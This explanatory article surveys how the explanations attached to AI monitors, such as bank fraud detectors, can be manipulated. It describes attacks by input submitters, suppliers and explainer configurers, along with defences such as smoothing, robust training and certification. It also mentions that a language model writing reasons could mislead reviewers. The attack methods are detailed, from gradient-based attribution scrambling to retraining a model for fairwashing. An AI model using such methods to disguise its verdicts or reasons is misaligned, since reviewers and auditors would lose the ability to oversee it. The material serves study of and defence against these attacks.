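# How the explanations of AI monitors can be manipulated, and what that means for human oversight

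## What a monitor's explanation is and who can interfere with it

An AI monitor is a system that judges inputs, outputs or behaviour and reports a verdict, such as "flag" or "clear". Banks use monitors to check payments, online platforms use them to check posts, and AI developers use them to check the work of other AI systems. Because a verdict alone contains little information, many monitors also give an explanation, such as a ranked list of features, a highlighted passage or a paragraph of reasons. The reviewer, who reads the verdict and decides whether to act on it, uses the explanation to judge whether to trust the verdict. Research since 2017 has shown that someone with a motive can change these explanations without changing the verdicts.

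Most of the experiments behind that finding used classifiers of images, credit applicants or crime risk, so applying the results to monitors is an inference. The inference is stronger for a fraud detector, which is usually the same kind of classifier with the same kind of explanation attached, than for a language model that writes out its reasons.

### From payment to decision

In an invented example, a bank customer sends €9,400 to a company abroad. The bank's monitor, a classifier trained on past cases, gives the payment a score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's threshold is 0.80, so the verdict is "flag". A second program, the explainer, then works out which features raised the score. It lists two: the money left the account within an hour of arriving (+0.55), and the customer had never paid this company before (+0.25). The remaining 0.10 is the score of an average payment. A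 reviewer in the fraud team reads all this and either freezes or releases the payment. The chain runs from input to verdict to explanation to reviewer to decision.

Working systems look much like this. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that searches for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A classifier reads 280 features of each customer, an explainer scores them, and a language model turns the ten with the largest scores into a short narrative. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100, and an analyst must review every flagged customer before the bank acts. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a design that sends the analyst the top three features and a comparison with the account's behaviour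 over the previous 30 days.

Many verdicts never reach a person. One card-payment system, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), scores transactions on a scale up to 1,000, and automatically approves those under 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts mainly see the transactions in between, about 15 per cent of the total. Explanations therefore matter most in the cases that are hardest to decide from the score alone. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) distinguish between the transaction data, the score and the explanation, all of which such an analyst may see. An analyst with all three can check the explanation against the transaction, but not against the monitor's computation.

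### The main forms of explanation

The explanations in these systems are post-hoc, meaning that a procedure separate from the monitor produces them after the monitor has reached its verdict. This separation lets a bank add an explainer to almost any monitor, but it also leaves the explanations open to attack. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations, that the explainer's account of a model can differ from what the model computes, and that an adversary can exploit the difference.

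Attributions are the most common form. They score each part of the input by how much it mattered to the verdict. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the monitor's score with respect to each input feature. Close to any one input, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the features, and these derivatives are the weights, so they indicate which features mattered. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to images. Each pixel's derivative measures how strongly a small change to that pixel would move the score, and plotting the sizes of the derivatives gives a "saliency map". Computing the derivatives normally requires access to the network's internals. They describe only the effects of small changes. For example, the derivative for "amount" estimates how the score would change if a payment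 were one euro larger, but it may not predict the score for a payment half the size.

LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, can work without access to the monitor's internals by querying it on altered copies of the input and recording how its score changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random parts of the input and collects the monitor's score for each altered copy. LIME then fits a linear model with only a few terms to these results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

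SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The invented payment shows the arithmetic. Knowing nothing about the payment, the expected score is 0.10. Knowing only that the money left within an hour raises it to 0.50, knowing only that the payee is new raises it to 0.20, and knowing both gives 0.90. If speed comes first, it adds 0.40 and the new payee adds another 0.40. If the payee comes first, it adds 0.10 and speed adds 0.70. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives 0.55 for speed and 0.25 for the payee, and together with the starting value these add up exactly to the score:

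f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.90

The usual versions of SHAP treat a feature as "unknown" by filling in values from other payments. Some of the resulting combinations are payments that no real customer would make. They lie off the data manifold, the small region of possible inputs where real cases fall. LIME's altered copies can have the same defect, and a dishonest supplier can exploit it.

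A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one, for instance five if-then rules that reproduce most of a monitor's verdicts. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of verdicts on which the two models match. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that two models can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could match the predictions well using the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", though the original never uses race. Rudin recommends using a monitor simple enough to read directly instead of a surrogate.

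Written reasons are sentences that a language model produces. The model may be a narrator that rewords an attribution, as at OCBC, or the monitor itself, which reads a case, gives a verdict and then writes a justification. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes that language models draft the rationales for money-laundering alerts, but warns that without constraints the rationales may not match the decision.

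The newest form of explanation translates activations into text. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a neural network's internal state at one point in its computation, so the method suits monitors that are language models, or AI systems being monitored. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match but does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers keep them readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries. Related tools include activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and the logit lens, which lists single words or word fragments.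 *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that any monitor that reads text can read the output of all three, so the reviewer may be another machine.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the verdict, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their field to stop treating these as one quality, since an explanation can have either without the other.

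Suppose the bank trains a text generator on the reasons that analysts wrote in old case files. For the €9,400 payment, the generator writes "rapid onward transfer to a new payee abroad", as an analyst would have. Nothing in its training ties that reason to the monitor's computation. If the monitor flagged the payment because of the customer's country of birth, the reason is plausible but unfaithful.

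Suppose that staff used to type a code into the reference field of confirmed fraud cases, that the code stayed in the training data, and that the monitor learned to treat it as a sign of fraud. An attribution that listed "reference field contains X7" first would be accurate but would look like a malfunction. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar medical case, in which a patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. An implausible explanation of this kind is valuable because it exposes a fault in the model.

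Reading an explanation closely does not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the monitor well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its verdict is right and random punctuation when its verdict is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, although the highlighted text had no bearing on the verdict. By the same logic, if a bank's reviewers improve after it adds explanations, the bank knows that the explanations are useful but not whether they are faithful.

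Researchers resort to indirect tests. A common one is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the verdict changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since every simplification loses information, and propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. That standard seems right for unintentional errors but less suitable when someone wants to mislead, because an adversary can pick the cases in which a mostly accurate explainer is wrong.

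### Who can interfere, and with what access

Whether anyone exploits the gap depends on who has a stake in what the reviewer believes. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the true explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. A developer debugging the payments monitor is in a cooperative setting. A bank that must explain a refusal to a customer who may sue is in an adversarial one, even if it uses the same monitor and explainer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, not as a property of the explanation.

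The customer, who submits the input, controls the amount, the timing, the payee and the message, but not the age of the account. Submitting a payment takes no special access, but to steer the explanation precisely, the customer must either know the monitor's weights and the explainer or run enough trial queries to find a suitable input. Bank customers normally see neither scores nor reasons, so an outsider would probably need a copy of the monitor or an accomplice.

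A supplier who builds the monitor controls its training data, architecture and weights, but the product must pass the buyer's tests. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two versions of this requirement. In the first, the altered model must be about as accurate as an unaltered one. In the stricter version, it must give nearly the same verdicts, including the mistakes. A supplier can also plant a backdoor, so that explanations look normal until an input contains a particular trigger. Using the backdoor requires control of an input as well as the model. Someone who only contributes training data has a more limited form of the supplier's access.

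Someone can change an explanation by choosing or configuring the explainer, without changing the monitor or the payment. Bordt and colleagues list the choice of algorithm, its parameters and the reference data among the things that let a provider shape an explanation. They also list the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which the builder sets. They argue that no measure of a feature's contribution is mathematically unique. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution satisfies three reasonable conditions, but this is compatible with Bordt and colleagues' view because the proof takes as given how the explainer fills in missing features. If the €9,400 payment is compared with payments by currency dealers, who all pass money on within the hour, speed contributes almost nothing to the explanation, even though the monitor has not changed and every calculation is correct.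 Someone who controls the whole pipeline can also report one model's verdict with another model's explanation. This is one route to fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

Finally, a language model that writes the reasons can mislead the reviewer without further access, because the reviewer reads its text directly. This can happen without anyone tampering with the model, for instance if training rewarded reasons that readers liked over accurate ones. OCBC prompts its narrator to cite only the ten features it receives and to name them, which lets someone compare the narrative with the attribution. Analysts also rate the narratives periodically, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, these ratings mostly measure plausibility.

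Two surveys have classified the attacks. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) sorts them by whether the attacker changes the data, the model, both, or the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger sort them by whether the attacker can reach the input, the model, or the whole system. Neither survey has a separate category for an explanation-writing model that misleads without an attacker causing it to.

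| Who interferes | Access needed | Baniecki and Biecek | Noppel and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter of the input | Ability to submit; for precise control, knowledge of the system or many queries | Change to data | Input manipulation |
| Builder or supplier | Control of training or of the finished weights | Change to model, sometimes with data | Model manipulation |
| Party that configures the explainer | Explainer settings and reference data | Change to explanation, or to the data behind it | Part of system manipulation |
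| Explanation-writing model | None beyond its normal task | No separate category | No separate category |

### Two different failures

Noppel and Wressnegger also classify attacks by outcome. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the verdict. An explanation-preserving attack changes the verdict but keeps the original, innocent-looking explanation; Baniecki and Biecek list this as "full disguise" when a backdoor produces it. A dual attack changes both, as in a "red herring", where the new explanation draws attention away from the changed verdict.

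These categories involve two failures that people often confuse. In the first, the explanation is false but the verdict is unchanged. Suppose the payments monitor flags the €9,400 transfer because of the customer's country of birth, but the reasons it gives the reviewer are speed and a new payee. The verdict may well be right, since the customer may be a launderer. But the reviewer is wrong about how the monitor works, and an auditor who relies on the same reasons will approve a monitor that discriminates. A launderer who cannot avoid the flag might also try to make the monitor give absurd reasons, hoping that the reviewer will dismiss a correct flag as a glitch.

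In the other failure, a persuasive explanation accompanies a wrong verdict. The launderer pays the foreign company small sums for months and waits a week before moving the money. The monitor clears the large transfer, citing "established payee" and "ordinary timing". This explanation is faithful because it gives exactly the reasons the monitor used. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, single out this combination because an explanation that fits the wrong verdict can raise a person's confidence in it. They expect that a novice might accept almost any explanation, whereas an expert would notice the error unless the case were ambiguous enough to support both readings. Experiments with human readers have tested how often misleading explanations succeed. If the reviewer sees only flagged cases, this failure appears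 when the monitor flags an innocent customer for reasons that look incriminating, such as someone who sold a car at noon and paid a builder's deposit at 12:30.

The two failures need different checks. Testing the explanation against the monitor's behaviour can expose the hidden use of country of birth, but it won't flag the launderer's well-prepared transfer. Comparing the monitor's verdicts with later police findings can reveal the missed launderer, but a bank could do that for years, with an excellent record, and never learn that the monitor was using country of birth.

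## Changing the input so that only the explanation changes

Someone who can only submit inputs may still be able to change a monitor's explanation without changing its verdict. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced this kind of attack on image classifiers. They altered photographs too slightly for a viewer to notice. The classifier gave the same labels, but the attribution moved to quite different parts of the picture.

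### Scrambling an attribution

The attack searches for the image whose attribution differs most from the original's, without changing any pixel value by more than a set amount ε or changing the label. The program takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that changes the attribution most, and keeps the best image that still gets the original label. Computing those directions requires the network's weights.

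Ghorbani and colleagues tested several versions of the attack. One lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another shifts the attribution's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the importance in a region the attacker picks. In one photograph, the classifier still recognised a trailer truck, but the attribution highlighted a cloud above the truck.

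The researchers measured how much the attributions changed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two attributions rank the pixels identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They also counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The main test used 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and three kinds of attribution: the simple gradient; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference image to the real one; and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network. By both measures, the attacks changed the attributions far more than random noise of the same size did, although those from integrated gradients changed least.

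Random noise also changed which pixels had the highest attributions. With ε at 8, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the attributions barely changed. A low overlap therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer would notice a different explanation. The movement of the centre of mass tracked visible change better.

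The attack also worked on explanations that use training examples instead of pixels. For a classifier that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, on average, after an alteration with ε = 8. In one case the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" increased, while the explanation changed from pictures of sunflowers to pictures of pink and red roses.

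Ghorbani and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could change the explanation without changing the prediction. For 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, they compared the direction that changes the attribution fastest with the direction that changes the prediction score fastest. The two were typically close to perpendicular, so an attacker can follow the first while barely moving along the second. In a single-layer model the two directions would coincide, so scrambling the explanation would also change the score. The result is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, are nearly always close to perpendicular. Still, it suggests that the weaknesses of explanations and predictions are largely unrelated, so making a monitor's verdicts robust may do little to protect its explanations.

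They also point out that the attribution method has not failed, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. In that narrow sense both explanations are faithful, and checking them against the network's derivatives would reveal no error. The reader goes wrong by assuming that two nearly identical inputs with the same verdict must have similar explanations.

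### Choosing the false explanation

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can control the new explanation in detail. In the paper's opening example, the attribution for an ordinary photograph spells out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

Let x be the original image, g(x) the network's output and h(x) the attribution. The altered image x_adv must meet three conditions:

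- The output stays about the same, g(x_adv) ≈ g(x). This covers the probabilities of all classes as well as the winning label.
- The attribution comes close to a target that the attacker has chosen, h(x_adv) ≈ h_target.
- The difference between x_adv and x is too small to see.

The attacker might take the attribution of a cat photograph as the target and a dog photograph as the starting point. A program then adjusts the dog's pixels step by step to reduce this quantity:

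‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

The first term shrinks as the dog's attribution approaches the cat's. The second, weighted by γ, grows if the output drifts. The search starts from the original image and moves in small steps, which helps keep the visible change small even though neither term limits it. Dombrowski and colleagues confirmed afterwards that the images still looked alike.

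One technical obstacle stands in the way. Many networks use a function called relu, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so its slope doesn't vary along either piece. A gradient attribution is already a derivative, and to learn how it responds to a pixel the program needs a derivative of that derivative. With relu this second derivative is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. The attacker therefore temporarily replaces relu with a smooth curve:

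softplus_β(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

For large β, softplus is nearly identical to relu, but it has a usable second derivative. Once the search ends, the attacker runs the finished image through the original relu network.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, with 100 randomly selected images for each method. The methods included the simple gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the network layer by layer. The attributions closely matched their targets. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 10⁻³. A change of that size would be far too small to bring a payment score of 0.90 below a threshold of 0.80. Results were comparable on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

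### Why a tiny change can turn the explanation around

The cause is the shape of the network's output. Inputs that produce the same output form a surface, much as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to the contour. To keep the output constant, an attacker has to move along the surface. The gradient keeps pointing the same way where the surface is flat, but where it bends sharply, a short move can change the gradient's direction a lot.

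Suppose a payments monitor measures how quickly money leaves an account, s, and how new the payee is, n, both from 0 to 1, and uses the larger number as its score. The payments that score 0.90 then lie on two straight lines that meet in a corner at s = 0.90, n = 0.90. Just to one side of the corner, at s = 0.90 and n = 0.89, the gradient of the score is (1, 0), so the explanation lists only speed. If the customer waits slightly longer and picks a slightly newer payee, so that s = 0.89 and n = 0.90, the score is still 0.90, but the gradient is (0, 1) and the explanation lists only the payee. A relu network can compute this score exactly, as n + relu(s − n), and a large network contains many such corners.

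Dombrowski and colleagues turned the idea into a bound for softplus networks:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output, and h is the gradient scaled to length one. The distance d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path between p and p₀ along the surface. λ_max is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, which measures how sharply the surface bends at the point and in the direction where it bends most. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The first inequality means that the explanation can turn by at most the maximum curvature times the distance between the inputs. The second means that β limits the maximum curvature.

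As β grows, softplus approaches relu and the limit on curvature rises to infinity, so the bound no longer constrains anything. The bound also uses distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so two images that look the same can be far apart by this measure. The theorem covers only the gradient method, and Dombrowski and colleagues rely on experiments for the others.

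Explanations can also be easier to manipulate when the input has more features. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and applies one curved function. If an attacker shifts every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the attribution is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of fixed length, that sum can grow as fast as the square root of the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the sum can be up to 388 times as large as with a single feature. The shifts are individually invisible, but their effects add up. Consistent with this, the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet photographs.

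### Smoothing the explanation

If sharp bends cause the problem, smoothing them should help. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which takes the verdict from the original network but computes the explanation on a copy that uses softplus with β around 1. In the payments example, the smoothed gradient is almost exactly (0.5, 0.5) on both sides of the corner, so the small change in the payment no longer alters the explanation.

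β-smoothing is closely related to SmoothGrad, an older technique that adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer network, averaging over infinitely many copies gives exactly the β-smoothed gradient if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods produce similar pictures. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing needs one.

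Both methods recovered the original explanation when applied to images that an attacker had already manipulated. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested a better-informed attacker, who manipulates the smoothed explanation directly. The resulting explanations resembled the attacker's targets much less than in the original attack, and the changes to the images were as visible or slightly more visible. This is encouraging, but the attack on smoothed explanations ran for 500 steps or fewer in five of its six configurations, whereas the original attack ran for 1,500 steps in five of six. An attacker who ran more steps might do better.

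β-smoothing makes explanations more stable, but Rieger and Hansen (2019) object in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* that it explains a different network from the one that made the decision, which defeats the purpose. The payments example shows this loss of faithfulness. For a payment with s = 0.90 and n = 0.30, a small change in n leaves the score at 0.90, so the payee has no influence on it. Yet the smoothed explanation gives the payee about 35 per cent of the weight. The smoothed copy of the network would score this payment at 1.34, which is off the scale.

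Rieger and Hansen propose averaging the attributions of several methods, without changing the network. An attack aimed at one method often has much less effect on another, so an attacker who doesn't know which explainer a bank uses is at a disadvantage. They also tested an attacker who knows exactly which methods go into the average. On 100 images, this attack still raised the correlation between the averaged attribution and the target by 0.54, a considerable gain, though smaller than the 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. By mean squared error, however, the average did hardly better than the plain gradient.

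### Training for stable explanations

A developer can also train the network itself to have stable attributions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, added a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss(x) + λ · max over nearby x′ of the size of IG(x, x′)

IG(x, x′) uses integrated gradients to divide the change in the loss between x and x′ among the input features. During training, the program looks for the nearby input at which these contributions are largest and adjusts the network to shrink them, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Standard adversarial training, which protects verdicts, is a weak special case because it penalises only the sum of the contributions. Contributions of +5 and −5 therefore cancel out, although the attribution has changed a great deal.

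For one photograph of a flower, an attack on a normally trained network left only 0.1 per cent of the 1,000 pixels that the explanation had ranked most important still in the top 1,000. With two versions of the new training, about 59 and 60 per cent remained. Chen and colleagues also improved robustness across four image collections, but the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped, which suggests that the optimiser had not really solved the problem. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) reports that instability limits the use of this training, and proposes minimising an upper bound on the attribution's change instead.

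Standard adversarial training alone does not seem to make attributions robust in practice. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) observed this in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, and *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) shows an example of an adversarially trained network whose attribution an attacker could still change. Both observations fit the near-perpendicular directions that Ghorbani and colleagues found.

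Methods that penalise curvature directly also make training about four times as slow, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026). The paper found that ordinary training with a large learning rate, meaning larger adjustments at each step, leads to networks with flatter output surfaces and more stable gradient attributions, with almost no extra computation. Its mathematical argument assumes, among other things, that training has nearly converged.

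The gains often did not extend to explanations based on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. Transformers normally pass these weights through a function called softmax, which makes them add up to one, and Mehrpanah and colleagues trace the failure to this normalisation. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised alternative restored the gains, though they present this as a way to locate the cause rather than a finished remedy. They also doubt that smoothing relu helps much in vision transformers, which already use smooth functions. Monitors built from language models are also transformers, so defences developed on older image networks may not suit them.

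### Proofs of stability

A defence that withstands the known attacks may fail against an adversary who adapts to it. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. Researchers first developed these proofs for predictions, and *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) extends some of them to explanations.

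Levine and colleagues certified how many of an attribution's top pixels must stay at the top when the image changes slightly. Their method averages attributions over noisy copies of the image, because a small change to the image can shift such an average only so far. If the scores of two pixels differ by enough, no change within the permitted size can reverse their order. Plain SmoothGrad gave useless guarantees. With the customary 50 copies, sampling error alone meant that two scores had to differ by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even 8,192 copies were not enough. The method worked only after they set the highest-scoring pixels in each attribution to one and all others to zero before averaging.

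Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certified individual pixels as important or unimportant. They compared 12 attribution methods on five networks, using 100 images. When they computed attributions for the input pixels, they could certify almost no pixels for most gradient-based methods. They could certify many more for LRP and for RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

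The guarantees hold only for very small changes. Anani and colleagues mostly used a radius of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, changing every value in such an image by 8 brightness steps out of 255 gives a distance of about 12. The 2017 attacks could therefore change an image by more than 100 times the distance the certificate covers. Certification also reduces accuracy. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise existing methods for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and giving overly cautious guarantees. They propose probabilistic guarantees that need only mild smoothing.

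A stable explanation can also be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at one network's final layer instead of at the input, they could certify a large share of the pixels because the gradients formed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Those gradients located the relevant object no better than chance. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly criticizes robust training for keeping explanations stable under attack without guaranteeing that the model uses the right features. A payments monitor that listed "speed" as the reason for every flag would pass any stability test, even if it had flagged every customer for their country of birth.

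### An attack without the weights

The 2017 and 2019 attacks both need the network's weights. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's predictions and explanations and alters the image in a single step.

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "dog" and ranks "cat" second. The attacker finds, in a collection of images, the one that the classifier most confidently labels "cat" and requests the explanation for it. The attacker then takes the pixel values that this explanation ranks highest and blends them into the same positions in the dog photograph, at perhaps 6 per cent cat to 94 per cent dog. The idea is that features of the runner-up class distort the explanation more than they affect the prediction. On CIFAR-10, the runner-up worked at least as well as any other class.

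The attack's effect depends heavily on the network. Pesce and colleagues measure it by adding up the absolute changes in an attribution and dividing by the size of the original. On ViT-B16, a vision transformer, blending 6 per cent into the top tenth of pixel values changed attributions from a version of SHAP by 109 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for random noise. The classifier's confidence moved by about 2.4 percentage points on average. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, the same settings changed attributions by 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for noise. With the faintest and smallest blend, noise changed attributions more than the attack did. The weak ResNet-18 results make the attack look less general than described.

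The attacker also has less control than in the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, because the blend disrupts the explanation without steering it towards a chosen target. Pesce and colleagues measured visibility with a similarity formula, so it is uncertain how often a person would spot the change. The attack doesn't require the model's weights, but it does require explanations, which a bank's customer would have to get elsewhere, for instance from a copy of the same commercial product.

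### Tests on security classifiers

Image classifiers are a poor stand-in for a monitor that reads a table of features. Mia and Pritom (2025) ran the closest published tests in *Explainable but Vulnerable*. They trained classifiers to detect phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops, then tried six published attacks on the classifiers' explanations. Two of the six attacks change only the input, and both mostly failed.

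One of these uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the numerical features of a case and keeps the versions whose SHAP explanation comes closest to a target. In a malware example, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations was 0.92, where 1 means no change in the ranking. In the other tests it was between 0.95 and 1. The few changes were mostly swaps between neighbouring features near the bottom of the ranking. Some of the altered feature values were far outside the normal range.

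The other attack targets gradient-based explanations. Mia and Pritom ran it on 50 cases from each dataset and counted a success when the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came very close to the target. It succeeded in 8 per cent of the online-shop cases and in none from the other datasets. A batch of 50 cases took between 1.9 and 22 hours. In the successful case they show, the feature ranking hardly moved, and the attack gave the website's domain name a fractional number of characters, which no real domain can have.

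These failures may partly reflect how Mia and Pritom ran the attacks. The inventors of the gradient-based attack had reported a success rate of at least 97.5 per cent on a malware dataset, but Mia and Pritom found no published code and had to rebuild the attack from its description. They also ran the genetic algorithm for only 20 rounds on neural networks, compared with 500 on simpler models.

However, such attacks are likely to be harder on tables than on images. The four datasets had between 8 and 29 features each after preparation, and the attacker could change only the numerical ones, of which the online-shop data had three. The square-root rule from the analysis of Ghorbani and colleagues gives a factor of about 5 for 29 features, about 17 for the 280 features of OCBC's money-mule classifier, and 388 for a photograph. That analysis concerns a very simple model, so these figures are only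 a rough guide. Features in a table also have to make sense together, and some can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, because a count of payments, for example, must be a whole number.

Unlike the image attacker, a launderer doesn't have to make changes invisible. A payment that is delayed an extra day or split up still looks ordinary, and in the two-feature example a modest delay helped replace one reason with another. The launderer would have to know where the corners are to exploit this deliberately.

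The other four attacks that Mia and Pritom tested alter the model or the explainer's comparison data, and were much better at hiding a chosen feature. On the evidence so far, a buyer of this kind of monitor has more reason to worry about the supplier, or whoever configures the explainer, than about the customer.

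## Changing the monitor so that only its explanations change

A supplier can mislead the reviewer about every case at once by altering the monitor itself. If a bank runs its own SHAP analysis on a monitor it has bought, a supplier that wants to mislead the bank must build the monitor so that a correctly run explainer produces misleading explanations. Researchers have found several ways to do this since 2019.

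### Where the builder is free to choose

Most of these attacks exploit the fact that real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. Suppose a payments table records the balance before a transfer, the amount, and the balance afterwards. If there are no fees, the balance afterwards always equals the balance before minus the amount, so real payments lie on a flat plane in a three-dimensional space. The bank trains and tests its monitor on real payments, which constrains the monitor's scores only on that plane. The builder can therefore choose the scores for impossible payments, such as one where a customer has €10,000, sends €9,400 and still has €8,000, without changing the verdict on any real payment.

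Many explainers depend on inputs that can't occur in real data. The gradient for "amount" measures how the monitor's output would change if the amount rose while both balances stayed the same, which can't happen in a real payment. Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create are also impossible.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) proves that the builder of a flexible enough model can change its prediction for any one case in a scored set without changing its predictions for the rest. The only exceptions are cases that the model can't distinguish. The theorem covers models whose last step is a weighted sum of learned features, as in most neural networks, and "flexible enough" roughly means having at least as many adjustable parameters as there are scored cases. The paper focuses on reversing the verdict on a particular person. But if the scored cases include an explainer's artificial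 queries, the theorem implies that a builder could change the model's answers to those queries and keep every verdict on the real cases in the set. It doesn't guarantee that verdicts on real cases outside the set would stay the same.

### Retraining a network to move its attributions

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three trained image classifiers and trained them further on a combined objective:

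loss = classification error + λ · (gap between the current attributions and the desired ones)

Some versions made the attributions uninformative, for instance by highlighting the border of every image or giving low scores to the pixels that had previously ranked highest. Another version swapped the explanations of two classes, so that in a composite picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the attribution for "African elephant" highlighted the fire engine.

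The effect carried over to images the networks had not seen in training. By the researchers' own thresholds, the uninformative versions succeeded between 81 and 99.9 per cent of the time on 10,000 such images for a network called VGG19. Across all three networks, 17 of 18 combinations of network, attack and attribution method succeeded more than half the time. Swapping worked less reliably. On 200 composite images, it succeeded about 95 per cent of the time for VGG19 with one attribution method, LRP, but almost never for DenseNet121.

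Accuracy on images fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. A buyer who checks only overall accuracy might accept that, but some individual verdicts must have changed. Heo and colleagues also tried a table of census data, which is closer to a fraud monitor's input. Their network relied heavily on race and sex to predict income. After retraining, LRP no longer showed this reliance, and accuracy was essentially the same.

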